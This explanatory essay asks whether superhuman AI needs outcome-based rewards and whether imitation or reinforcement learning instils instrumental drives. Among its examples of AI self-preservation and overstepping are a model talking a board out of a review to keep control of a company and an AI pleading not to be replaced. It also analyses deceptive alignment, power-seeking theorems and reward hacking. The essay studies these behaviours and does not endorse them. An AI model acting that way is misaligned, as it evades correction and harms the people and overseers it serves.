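Entrants in forecasting contests give probabilities for world events, such as a government falling by a certain date. Agence France-Presse reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In a separate comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson found a statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. AI has therefore caught up with the best human teams at this kind of forecasting but hasn't clearly passed them.

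You can't tell from a contest ranking how the winners learned to forecast. Bots generally run on commercial language models that have had reward training for other tasks, and their developers add news searches and often average several forecasts. Researchers have published two ways to train the forecasting itself. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues collected a model's written forecasts on past questions, kept those that had beaten the human crowd, and trained the model to imitate them. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning on past questions from a prediction market. Their 14-billion-parameter model at least matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1.

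Turtel and colleagues called their method outcome-based, and it fits the definition, because the reward reinforces whatever reasoning led to a good forecast. But the event being forecast also serves as a label, because a model rewarded for its forecast of last year's election can't change who won, although it might learn to look for a leaked answer. Rewarding profits from live trading would be different, because large bets move prices and a rich enough trader could help bring about the events it had bet on.

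The contests are therefore weak evidence about whether superhuman forecasting needs rewards. The weather models are stronger evidence because their training is public and consists of matching weather records.

### Design by search

A program can use a predictor to design things by searching for an input that gives a desirable prediction. BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. It starts with a candidate sequence and adjusts it until AlphaFold 2 predicts a good fit. A second network, also trained on known structures, then refines the sequence. In laboratory tests, between 10 and 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target. Neither network had learned from the success or failure of earlier designs, and nobody could design such proteins by unaided thought.

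DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for computer programs instead.

1. A controlling program selects some of the best solutions found so far and shows them to Google's Gemini language models.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
3. An automatic scorer runs the changed programs.
4. The controlling program stores the best ones, and the cycle repeats.

Gemini's weights stay fixed throughout. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method of its kind since 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

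This process optimizes outcomes, but it does so in the program around the model. The run changes the collection of stored solutions and leaves Gemini no more inclined to seek anything than before. Whether drives can arise therefore depends on what the solutions are and how the scorer judges them. Acquiring money would not improve the score of a method for multiplying matrices. But if the stored solutions were instructions for agents that run businesses, and the scorer measured profit, the same cycle would favour instructions that led agents to acquire money and access. Many rounds of imitating successes would have the same effect.

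BindCraft and AlphaEvolve are both consistent with Byrnes's broad version of the second premise, that superhuman performance needs optimization of outcomes somewhere. BindCraft is a counterexample to the narrower version, that the optimization must happen in training. AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence against the narrower version because Google had already trained Gemini partly with rewards.

Search of this kind also needs a fast, inexpensive test. A program that takes one second to check a solution can check about 600,000 in a week, while a laboratory experiment that takes a week gives one result. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. BindCraft avoids most of the wait by using AlphaFold's prediction in place of the experiment,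 which works as long as the prediction is good.

### A scientist that doesn't act

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants to build a superhuman predictor that takes no actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described the design, Scientist AI, in 2025. One part generates theories that might explain the data. Another estimates how probable an answer is by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those with better support. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.

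Scientist AI would also treat text differently from a language model. If an astrologer writes that Mars causes wars, a language model learns to write similar sentences in similar contexts. Scientist AI would record only that the astrologer wrote this, and would treat whether Mars causes wars as a separate unknown. The astrologer might have written the sentence because it is true, or because of what astrologers believe. A user who asked about Mars should then get the probability that the claim is true, instead of an imitation of what people write about it.

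In 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues added a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety. Under their assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors with random starting weights that are dangerous at any one level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers expect R to be small because causing a serious, difficult harm would take many coordinated wrong answers. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

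Nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper also gives requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but no finished algorithm, and it excludes the safety of agents built around the predictor. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, is still developing the components, so Scientist AI remains a proposal for superhuman prediction. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating the components at scale, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

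### Whether choosing experiments requires a goal

Science also involves finding new data. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the best way to do science is to seek information as an agent, so a laboratory that forbids this will fall behind one that allows it. The essay adds that a learner needs either prior assumptions or the ability to act before it can tell whether two things occur together because one causes the other or because something else causes both. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on such assumptions would only be organizing what people already know.

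The theoretical point shows that someone must intervene in the world, but it doesn't have to be the model. If doctors give a drug to patients chosen at random, anyone can later use the recorded results to tell cause from coincidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose that Scientist AI suggest experiments and people carry them out.

The system would prefer the experiments it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under one and a 10% chance under the other. Either result would leave one theory at 90% and the other at 10%, reducing the uncertainty, measured as entropy, from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. An experiment equally likely to come out positive under both theories would not reduce it at all.

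This preference is a limited goal. The part of the system that suggests experiments would even learn through a reward, the estimated gain in information, though the estimate uses simulated results rather than real ones. The critics are therefore right that the design isn't entirely free of goals. But a system whose goal is to learn as much as possible from the next experiment has little reason to acquire a larger laboratory, which would help only in later experiments, while a system with the same goal for the next century would have a strong reason. Bengio and colleagues also recognize that a system choosing real experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and they propose excluding plans that do this from the options it considers.

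The practical objection is harder to answer. Scientists often change an experiment several times in an afternoon, and a system that waits for people to approve and perform each version will be slower than one that doesn't. Nobody knows how much slower, because nobody has built both systems and compared them.

### Acting for a long time

Bengio now believes that the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. A natural way would be for a program to propose plans, use the predictor to forecast what each would lead to, and carry out the best one. This would resemble how BindCraft designs proteins, but the plans would be for something like a business or a research project.

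This is much harder with long plans. Searching for the best prediction also finds the predictor's worst mistakes. Suppose a program compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The plan that looks best will on average seem about 3.2 points better than it is. A laboratory test exposes such an error about a protein within weeks, and a failed protein does little damage, but an error in a five-year business plan may take years to show.

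Reinforcement learning deals with the problem by letting a model try its plans and learn from what happens. Developers could instead record each plan and its result, then train a later version of the predictor with the results as labels, without rewarding any plan. The predictor would then learn from consequences without outcome-based training. The planning program would still optimize outcomes whenever it ran, and any drives would have to come from that optimization. If the method worked as well as reinforcement learning, the narrow version of the second premise would be false for long autonomous action too.

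So far, the evidence for this kind of ability comes from systems trained on outcomes. The leading AI agents, which can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have had reward training on top of imitation. In predicting protein folding or the weather, a model faces no opponent working against its predictions and doesn't have to recover from its own earlier actions. Success at those tasks therefore gives little reason to expect that prediction alone would be enough to run a company.

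| Kind of ability | Example | Training that produced it | Is outcome-based training needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and number of copies | Any model run on enough hardware | Whatever produced the original model | No |
| Breadth of knowledge | Language models that handle 200 languages | Imitation of human text | No |
| Predicting nature | AlphaFold 2, WeatherNext | Matching measurements and records | No |
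| Predicting text and experimental results | GPT-3, the base models tested on BrainBench | Imitation of human text | No |
| Forecasting world events | Contest bots of 2026 | Imitation and rewards, in unknown proportions | Unknown, and not yet clearly superhuman |
| Designing proteins | BindCraft | Matching measured structures, followed by search | No, but the search optimizes a predicted outcome |
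| Designing programs | AlphaEvolve | Imitation and rewards, followed by search with a scorer | Unknown, and the search optimizes a measured outcome |
| Long autonomous action | Software agents of 2026, superhuman mainly in speed | Imitation followed by rewards | Unknown, with no strong example that lacks it |

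## Whether imitation is free of instrumental drives

The plan to rely on imitation and use rewards sparingly assumes that imitation itself doesn't produce instrumental drives. The mild behaviour of early chat models supports that assumption. So does the fact that next-word training doesn't reward a model for influencing the text it predicts.

### Why influencing the text earns nothing

During pretraining, a model reads a text that already exists and gives a probability to each word in turn. Its loss on a text of n words is

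−log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where w₁ to wₙ are the words on the page and the vertical bar means "given". The model predicts the fourth word from the real first three, even if it expected a different third word.

Suppose half the letters in a training set begin with "Yes" and half with "No". "Thanks" always follows "Yes", while one of eight equally common excuses follows "No". A model that gives these true probabilities has a loss of 1 bit on the first word. On the second word, its loss is 0 bits after "Yes" and 3 bits after "No", an average of 1.5 bits, so its total loss is 2.5 bits.

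Favouring "Yes" would not lower the model's loss, even though letters that begin with "Yes" are easier to predict. If the model raised the probability of "Yes" to 90%, its average loss on the first word would rise to 1.74 bits. Its loss on the second word would stay at 1.5 bits, because half the letters would still begin with "No". If the model instead wrote the first word itself and were rewarded for predicting the second, it could write "Yes" every time and always predict the second word correctly.

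*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property of next-word training consequence-blindness, meaning that an output's effects don't influence whether training favours it. Money, influence and continued operation are useful only for their effects, so this training gives a model no reason to seek them as a means to better predictions.

A consequence-blind model can still think ahead. Working out how a chess opponent would reply helps it predict the next move. Language models also prepare for words they will predict later. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Training encourages this because later predictions use earlier calculations, and a model may even give up a little accuracy on one word to do better on the words that follow. As in the weather models, this preparation affects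 only the network's own calculations.

The argument weakens when the training text comes from other models. A released model's answers end up on web pages that its successors train on, so the text is no longer independent of what models do. No update rewards a model for shaping its successors' data, but habits can spread this way, as can the hidden traits that models sometimes pass on to one another. Also, even if training doesn't depend on the consequences of a model's outputs, the model may still choose outputs for their consequences. Training selects for accurate predictions, and a network might make them through a process that has goals of its own.

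### Cohen and Hutter's case for safe imitators

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter) argues that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very poorly, and training pushes an imitator towards accuracy.

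One weakness of this argument is that what people did in the past depended on what they could do as well as what they wanted. Several conquerors would presumably have gone further if their armies had let them. An imitator could copy such an attempt, and it might have advantages the conqueror lacked, such as speed, numbers and combined expertise. The claim about extinction is stronger, since hardly anyone has wanted that.

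Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. One, which they trace to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, is that excellent prediction requires internal goals. According to this argument, a system predicting something difficult has to choose what to think about, and it chooses with the goal of predicting well. More computers, and control over the people who own them, would help it predict better, so the part of the network that makes these choices might try to get both.

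They reply that, to pursue a goal, the attention-directing part of the network needs a model of what its choices do. In a simple model, a choice affects only the calculation in progress. A more complicated model adds that the choice changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which can affect the world around it. Both models explain everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. Learning tends to favour the simpler model, so the attention-directing part would not learn that it could acquire anything. Its goal would also be very short-term, since it would only have to get the current prediction right.

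Cohen and Hutter answer the objection that a system that predicts people must already know a great deal about Earth, including its computers. They argue that this knowledge isn't enough to compare options, because the system also has to work out what would happen if it chose differently. To do that, it must connect its choices to one particular machine in its picture of the world, which adds complexity without improving its predictions. This is a reasonable argument about which beliefs training would favour, but it is not a measurement of what large networks have learned.

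Another argument is that an imitator of human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that a planner would work out that controlling people is useful. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only returns a plan. It might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but the factory won't be built unless something sends them. Developers now connect language models to email and bank accounts, so a plan in the output may well be carried out. But if the imitation is good, it will be the plan a person would have made.

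Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility of deceptive alignment in 2019, using examples from reinforcement learning. A network might develop a part that has its own goal and predicts well during training only so that training leaves it unchanged. After the network's release, that part would pursue its goal.

Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network must also contain a part that works out what a human would do, or it could not predict well. During training, the scheming part would do nothing except approve the other part's answers. Training should therefore replace the scheming part with a constant "yes", or put its weights to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The argument is harder to make if the same weights serve both purposes.

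Cohen and Hutter also reject the remaining three arguments:

- "Achieve the goal" is a simpler idea than "achieve the goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. They reply that it would predict badly, because nobody in the data takes over the world just to make sure of finishing a task.
- A model might come to believe that it is writing a story about an AI that takes over, and continue the story. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would describe a takeover without achieving one.
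- A model might suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and plan to slip in harmful errors later. They reply that a simpler theory explains the same data without the beings.

The reply about the story is least reassuring when a model is connected to real tools, because a story that fails as a plan for world domination could still include deleting someone's files.

### Predictors and actresses

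In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky made a related argument that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, anyone can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them, and write down 8,633 followed by the two primes. A model that has read only "8,633" must factor the number to predict what comes next. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper could require knowing how the experiment would turn out, which the researchers learned by running it.

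A model also has to predict which mistakes a person will make, which is different from being prone to those mistakes. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who plays someone accurately, errors included, but may be much cleverer than that person. He wrote that because predicting humans is a different and harder task than being human, it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking as humans do. If he is right, we can infer little about a model's motives from the friendly text it produces.

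Byrnes, who is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about future AI, rejects this picture of language models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that it relies on how prediction works in people, who can expect a word without choosing to say it. An actress therefore needs a motive to stay in character, and she may have other motives too. A pretrained model outputs its prediction without making any such choice, so a hidden motive would have no effect on what it outputs.

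Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay also pointed out that it describes the task a model is trained on, which doesn't determine how the trained model does it. Perfect prediction would require superhuman intelligence, but no model comes close to perfect prediction. A network that predicts moderately well might use something much closer to human habits of thought.

In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional debate by Zack M. Davis, one character calls language models "a statistical mirror of human common sense". She notes that when base models fail to mimic people, for instance by repeating a phrase over and over, they also fail to do anything useful. If a capable agent were producing the imitation, it would presumably remain capable when the imitation broke down.

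Byrnes's answer removes the main reason to expect an actress, but it can't rule out that some network will contain one. He also warns against treating models as simply human. They sometimes respond to unfamiliar situations in ways people wouldn't, and they are trained on fiction and raw data as well as ordinary human behaviour.

### Ambition and self-preservation in human writing

Even a model with no goals of its own learns from people who have them. Novelists, politicians and job applicants all write to get something, and many of them want to survive, get ahead and be free of others' control. Bengio and colleagues make this argument in the paper that proposed Scientist AI. A model trained on everyone's writing learns many different characters, and the words in its context determine which one it plays. A character's goals can shape what the model writes even if the user never mentions them.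 Some characters, if put in the position of an AI, would deceive people to preserve themselves.

Consequence-blindness doesn't prevent a model from simulating a character who seeks power, because it concerns only why training favours an output. If the next sentence in a usurper's diary is a plan to seize the throne, next-word training favours that sentence because the usurper wrote it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes the result as seeking power for the simulated character, not for the model simulating it. The character can still harm people if it controls a real bank account.

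Bengio and colleagues also worry about AI that combines ordinary human motives with much greater than human abilities. An ambitious official can write perhaps fifty flattering letters a day. Ten thousand copies of a model that imitates the official, though no more ambitious, could write to everyone in a country overnight, and each copy could draw on more knowledge than any person has.

But human writing also contains a lot of restraint. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this restraint is why early chat models were mostly sincere. Suppose that 45% of a base model's responses are nice and would stay nice, 5% are nice but would turn into a betrayal if the chance arose, and 50% are rude or incoherent. Raters can remove the last group, but they can't tell the first two apart. Training on their ratings would therefore make 90% of responses lastingly nice and 10% treacherous, the same nine-to-one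 ratio as before. The ratio comes from the pretraining text, in which people who act nicely seldom turn out to be plotting.

### Changing what the model reads about AI

When a developer tells a model it is an AI assistant, the model can also draw on what people have written about AI, much of which is about machines that turn against their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how much this matters by training language models from scratch on different texts. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

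The researchers trained four models. The first learned from ordinary web text and other standard data, and the second from the same data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary data plus invented news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models was given documents about AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other was given documents about systems behaving well.

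The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad option, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would always help with many different goals. The researchers had based the invented documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and left out another 1,503 as a check.

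The table gives the share of answers that chose the bad option. The last column shows this share on the first set of scenarios after further training as an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios kept out | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
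| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar drop on held-out scenarios shows that the model hadn't just memorized answers. Much of the effect also remained after assistant training, which used about 2 million example conversations and then about 260,000 comparisons between better and worse replies. The gap between the two models was 36 percentage points before this training. Afterward, it was 25 points with the instruction to be harmless and 22 points without it.

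Surprisingly, after assistant training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added such documents only in the last 1% of base training, the model chose the bad option 74% of the time before assistant training and 43% of the time after assistant training with the harmlessness instruction.

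A model that answered at random would choose the bad option half the time. A small model that often misunderstood the question would score about the same, so the 45% for ordinary text is weak evidence that web text makes models seek power. The 74% is more informative because it is well above chance. That model had learned to prefer options such as avoiding shutdown without ever receiving a reward for results.

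Choosing between two written options is much easier than carrying out a plan, and these models were far too weak to act as agents. The researchers didn't test whether the good habits would survive training on verifiable rewards, which developers now use heavily. Adding fiction about virtuous AI systems had much less effect than adding documents about the high-stakes situations that the test covered.

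### Copied drives and convergent drives

A model can copy a drive from examples of people or characters who have it, as the model that chose the bad option 74% of the time copied its preference from documents. A convergent drive comes from pursuing a goal, and it would appear even in an agent that had never seen an example. Omohundro's chess robot, for instance, would protect itself to keep winning games.

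An instrumental drive to survive and one copied from human writing can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose an AI runs a charity's website and learns that a better program will replace it tomorrow. If the AI's only goal is for the charity to do well, and it trusts the new program, it has a reason to help with the handover. An AI that has copied the fear of death from human writing might plead to stay, even though this would hurt the charity.

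Copied and convergent drives also respond differently to attempts to remove them. Developers can weaken a copied drive by changing the examples, as Tice and colleagues did with 1% of the text, or by having the model play a different character. Removing the examples would not eliminate a convergent drive, because a capable agent could work out again that money and access are useful. The drive would also become more effective as the agent got better at planning, and could take forms that no human had thought of.

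The classical theory of Omohundro and Bostrom predicted convergent instrumental drives from an agent's pursuit of its goal. Because a base model is trained to imitate text, we can't confirm or refute the theory by observing whether the model begs for its life or acts gently.

In practice, imitation doesn't fully avoid instrumental drives, because people have them too. An entrepreneur raises money partly because money helps with almost any plan, and a good imitation of her would do the same. But it would also stop raising money when she would, and copy her willingness to step down if the board dismisses her. This is a possible answer to MIRI's view that skill at long projects brings resistance to interference. Many people who can run a five-year project will accept being replaced, so an imitator could learn from them both to persist and to accept replacement.

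Human patterns of behavior only loosely limit the drives an imitator copies from people. Those patterns include the behavior of fraudsters and dictators, and they limit what an imitator tries to do more than what thousands of copies of it could achieve. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator is unlikely to cause human extinction, but it could still commit fraud or help with a coup while faithfully imitating someone.

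The relocation claim is therefore right that next-word training gives a model no incentive to develop convergent drives, but a model can still seek power by imitating people who do. Outcome-based training can then strengthen these copied drives. The model doesn't have to discover by trial and error that extra money or access is useful, because it has read about many people who acted on that knowledge. If acting the same way earns more reward, training will make the model do it more often, including in situations where the people it copied would have held back.

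## Rewards for checked answers and rewards for effects on the world

Whether outcome-based training strengthens a drive depends on what the model can do during training, and on whether acting on the drive earns it more reward. Training can't reward a model for taking money if all it can do is write proofs, but it could if the model runs a company and has opportunities to take money every day.

### How a useful habit earns credit

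When a reward depends only on the final result, the usual training methods give every step of an attempt the same credit. A step that made no difference turns up about equally often in successes and failures, so its gains and losses cancel over many attempts. A step that helped, even if only as preparation, turns up more often in successes, so the model becomes more likely to take it.

If a model shows a habit in a share p of its attempts, the average push that training gives the habit is proportional to

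p × (1 − p) × (success rate with the habit − success rate without it)

Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. In 10% of its attempts at each kind, it starts by gathering more computer access than it needs, which raises its success rate by 10 percentage points. On one kind of task, it also uses a trick in 10% of its attempts, which raises its success rate by 40 points. Training reinforces the trick four times as much as the access-gathering on that kind of task, but doesn't reinforce it at all on the other 99. Over all of training, the access-gathering gets 25 times as much reinforcement as the trick.

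This assumes that the model learns one general habit rather than a separate habit for each task. If it does, training on many tasks favours whatever helps with most of them, and having more resources often helps. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong optimization therefore favours staying in operation and gaining abilities, because both give the model more ways to score well. They expect it to favour resisting human control too, because controls remove some of those ways.

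Training doesn't reinforce a habit if the model never tries it, because p is then zero, or if the habit makes no difference to success, because the last term is then zero. For example, training doesn't push a model towards resisting shutdown if nobody tries to shut it down during training, or if resisting never works.

### A proof checker and a company's profit

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the planet into computers to do it. The story makes sense for a machine that has the proof as its goal and can act on the world, but it doesn't describe what happens when developers train a model with a proof checker.

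In that training, the model can only write text for the checker. Money wouldn't help, because it can't make an invalid proof valid and the model has nobody to pay. More computing power would help, but the model can't get more if every attempt has the same fixed budget. The model can gain by reasoning for longer, if its developers allow that, or by exploiting a bug in the checker. That would be cheating, but it would give the model no reason to want influence over people.

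Suppose the model runs a company and its reward is the company's profit for the year. This is an open-world reward, which depends on the effects of a system's actions in an environment it can change. Cash, customer data, exclusive contracts and friendly officials all help the model increase profit, and so does staying in charge. If the company makes $1 million a month and the board replaces the model at the end of June, the model gets credit for $6 million instead of $12 million. Anything that makes the replacement 10 percentage points less likely is worth $600,000 on average, so training would reinforce talking the board out of a review by email just as it would reinforce making a good sale.

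The details of the reward still matter. A model scored only on this year's profit gets no reward for being in charge next January, and might sell equipment the company will need by then. Developers can't wait a year for each reward, so they would probably train on thousands of simulated companies. The model could then learn only from what the simulation contained, so training would not reward bribery if the simulated officials never took bribes.

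### Tasks in between

Most of the work that developers want from AI agents lies between these two cases.

| Task | What earns the reward | What else could help the model earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | A checker accepts the text | More reasoning time, a bug in the checker |
| Coding with tools | The program passes its tests | Passwords, wider file access, control of the tests |
| Using a computer | A booking or form ends up as requested | Other people's accounts, permission to skip confirmations |
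| Research over several days | An experiment gives a better result | Computing time, help from other agents, freedom from interruption |
| Running a company | Profit | Almost any resource |

A program can compute the reward in every row of the table, including the last. "Verifiable" describes how developers calculate a reward, but the pressure towards instrumental drives depends on what the model can do to earn it. Coding with tools is a standard example of training on verifiable rewards, yet a coding agent with network access can already benefit from acquiring passwords and extra machines. Developers could remove much of that pressure without changing the reward, by fixing the agent's resources and keeping the tests out of its reach.

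### Share, length and generality

According to the 2026 essay that traced power-seeking to credit assignment, the result will probably depend on the share of training spent on reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they require.

The share of training that uses rewards matters because imitation and reward training can push a model toward different behavior. If this share is the main factor, a developer who greatly increases reward training should see more power-seeking even if the tasks stay the same. According to the essay, this would probably happen with some delay, because imitation comes first and seems to shape a model more strongly. A decent character also seldom makes a model worse at mathematics, so reward training would do little to remove it.

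Task length matters because preparation helps only with the work that comes after it. If getting extra access takes five minutes and shortens the remaining work by 10%, it is worthwhile only when more than 50 minutes of work remain. A model trained on millions of short problems should therefore have weaker instrumental drives than one trained on week-long projects, even with the same total amount of reward training. Optimizing one step at a time, as MONA does, is the extreme case of a short horizon.

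How far a habit spreads depends on how general the training tasks are. AlphaGo Zero learned everything from the results of games that lasted hundreds of moves, but it could apply what it learned only to Go. Training on tasks that require many kinds of problem-solving and give feedback from the real world should produce habits that a model also uses on other tasks.

These factors are useful, but they leave out whether resources affect the reward. A month of work on one proof is long and demanding, but money doesn't help a model that can't spend it. A campaign fundraising task may take only an hour, yet every successful attempt brings in money.

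The early signs would also be hard to recognize because they resemble what a good employee does. The essay suggests that a model might protect its goal by refusing to be distracted in the middle of a task, or seek power by first logging in to a server it will need.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the classical claim mathematically. They asked how an agent that always chooses perfectly would behave under most of the rewards it might have.

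Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle in room A, B or C. Each of the four endings has a different reward, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the agent picks the ending with the highest. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being off gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent stays on in the other 18, or three-quarters. For a similar example, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the fraction is at least three-quarters, while the earlier paper had proved at least half. If staying on led to a million possible endings, the agent would switch itself off in about one assignment in a million.

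Turner and colleagues define power roughly as the reward an agent could obtain from its current position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can still choose among three rooms gets 3/4 on average, because it can pick the highest of three such numbers.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches similar results without assuming that the agent's goal is a sum of rewards over time. Survival seldom takes any possibility away, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Free information doesn't either, because the agent can ignore it. If a resource improves an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, any agent with preferences will accept some risk to get the resource.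 Real choices are seldom this simple, because gaining one option usually means giving up another.

Turner and colleagues' proofs cover agents that choose perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Trained systems rarely choose perfectly or see everything. The researchers expected their main conclusions to hold more widely, and they conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it. Turner later agreed with a critic that studying optimal behaviour had been misguided, though he still thought the theorems were relevant to agents that plan with goals of their own.

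The results also depend on the agent's surroundings. A model that can only write proofs keeps its options open by not committing to one line of argument too early. A model that runs a company could do so by holding cash, avoiding long contracts and staying in charge.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore seize it. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that a theorem can show that AI threatens humanity's survival only if it shows that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently. Turner's theorems support much weaker conclusions, about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

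He also offers a counterexample in which developers replace the single "off" ending with Dreamland, a place that an agent can never leave and that has many harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. With nine of these states and three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in nine assignments out of twelve. The same counting argument now implies that most agents will go to Dreamland and stay there. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same as being off, then counting endings is a poor guide to behaviour.

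Counting also leaves out how an agent came to have its values. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Only the first is decent, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. He is still unlikely to become one, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises the same objection about AI, arguing that developers choose rewards with some care, while the theorems make almost no assumptions about what they choose.

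This is a convincing objection to predicting an agent's motives by counting possible reward functions. It is a much weaker objection to the premise that training on outcomes produces instrumental drives, because that premise can be about one particular reward. For example, cash and continued control raise a company's profit, and we can see this without counting reward functions. If a developer trains on profit, we can no longer rely on careful design to give us a reward that doesn't favor power.

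Thorstad could still reply that a language model understands morality well enough not to pursue profit at any cost. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about how a model would act after long training in which ruthless plans earned more reward, since a person can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

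But his distinction between degrees of power matters here. Many managers hoard cash and delay their own replacement without wanting to rule the world, and a model could learn to do the same. Such a model would have instrumental drives, which is enough to satisfy the premise, but a further argument would be needed to show that those drives lead to catastrophe.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

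In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Because these are seldom about the reward, Turner considered it a mistake to describe reinforcement learning as producing an agent that wants reward, as people often do.

Turner gives the example of someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and the habit of taking out a wallet at the till. The person becomes more likely to go for pizza, without having thought about reward. In the same way, if a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot learns to put rubbish in bins. If it later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it. Pressing it might even make the robot care about the button and neglect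 the rubbish.

Selecting models for high reward doesn't determine which goal they learn. If the rewarded object is the only red one in every training room, training selects for going to red objects as strongly as for seeking reward. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but most people want other things.

Turner limited this argument to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without a separate part that plans ahead. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One plausible case is a program that predicts future reward and searches for the actions with the highest prediction. Byrnes expects superintelligence to work in a broadly similar way. Turner also revised part of the argument in *2025 era reward hacking does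 not show that reward is the optimization target*. In 2022 he had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had formed other values. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about it from the start. He still doubted that ordinary training would produce a model that cared mainly about the reward signal.

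If Turner is right, premise 3 still holds in a different form. A model running a company might hoard cash because training had strengthened that habit, even if it didn't care about its score. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent came to value the means as well as the goal. It was trained to open chests with keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a language model is much less likely to make this mistake, since it can explain why keys are useless on their own.

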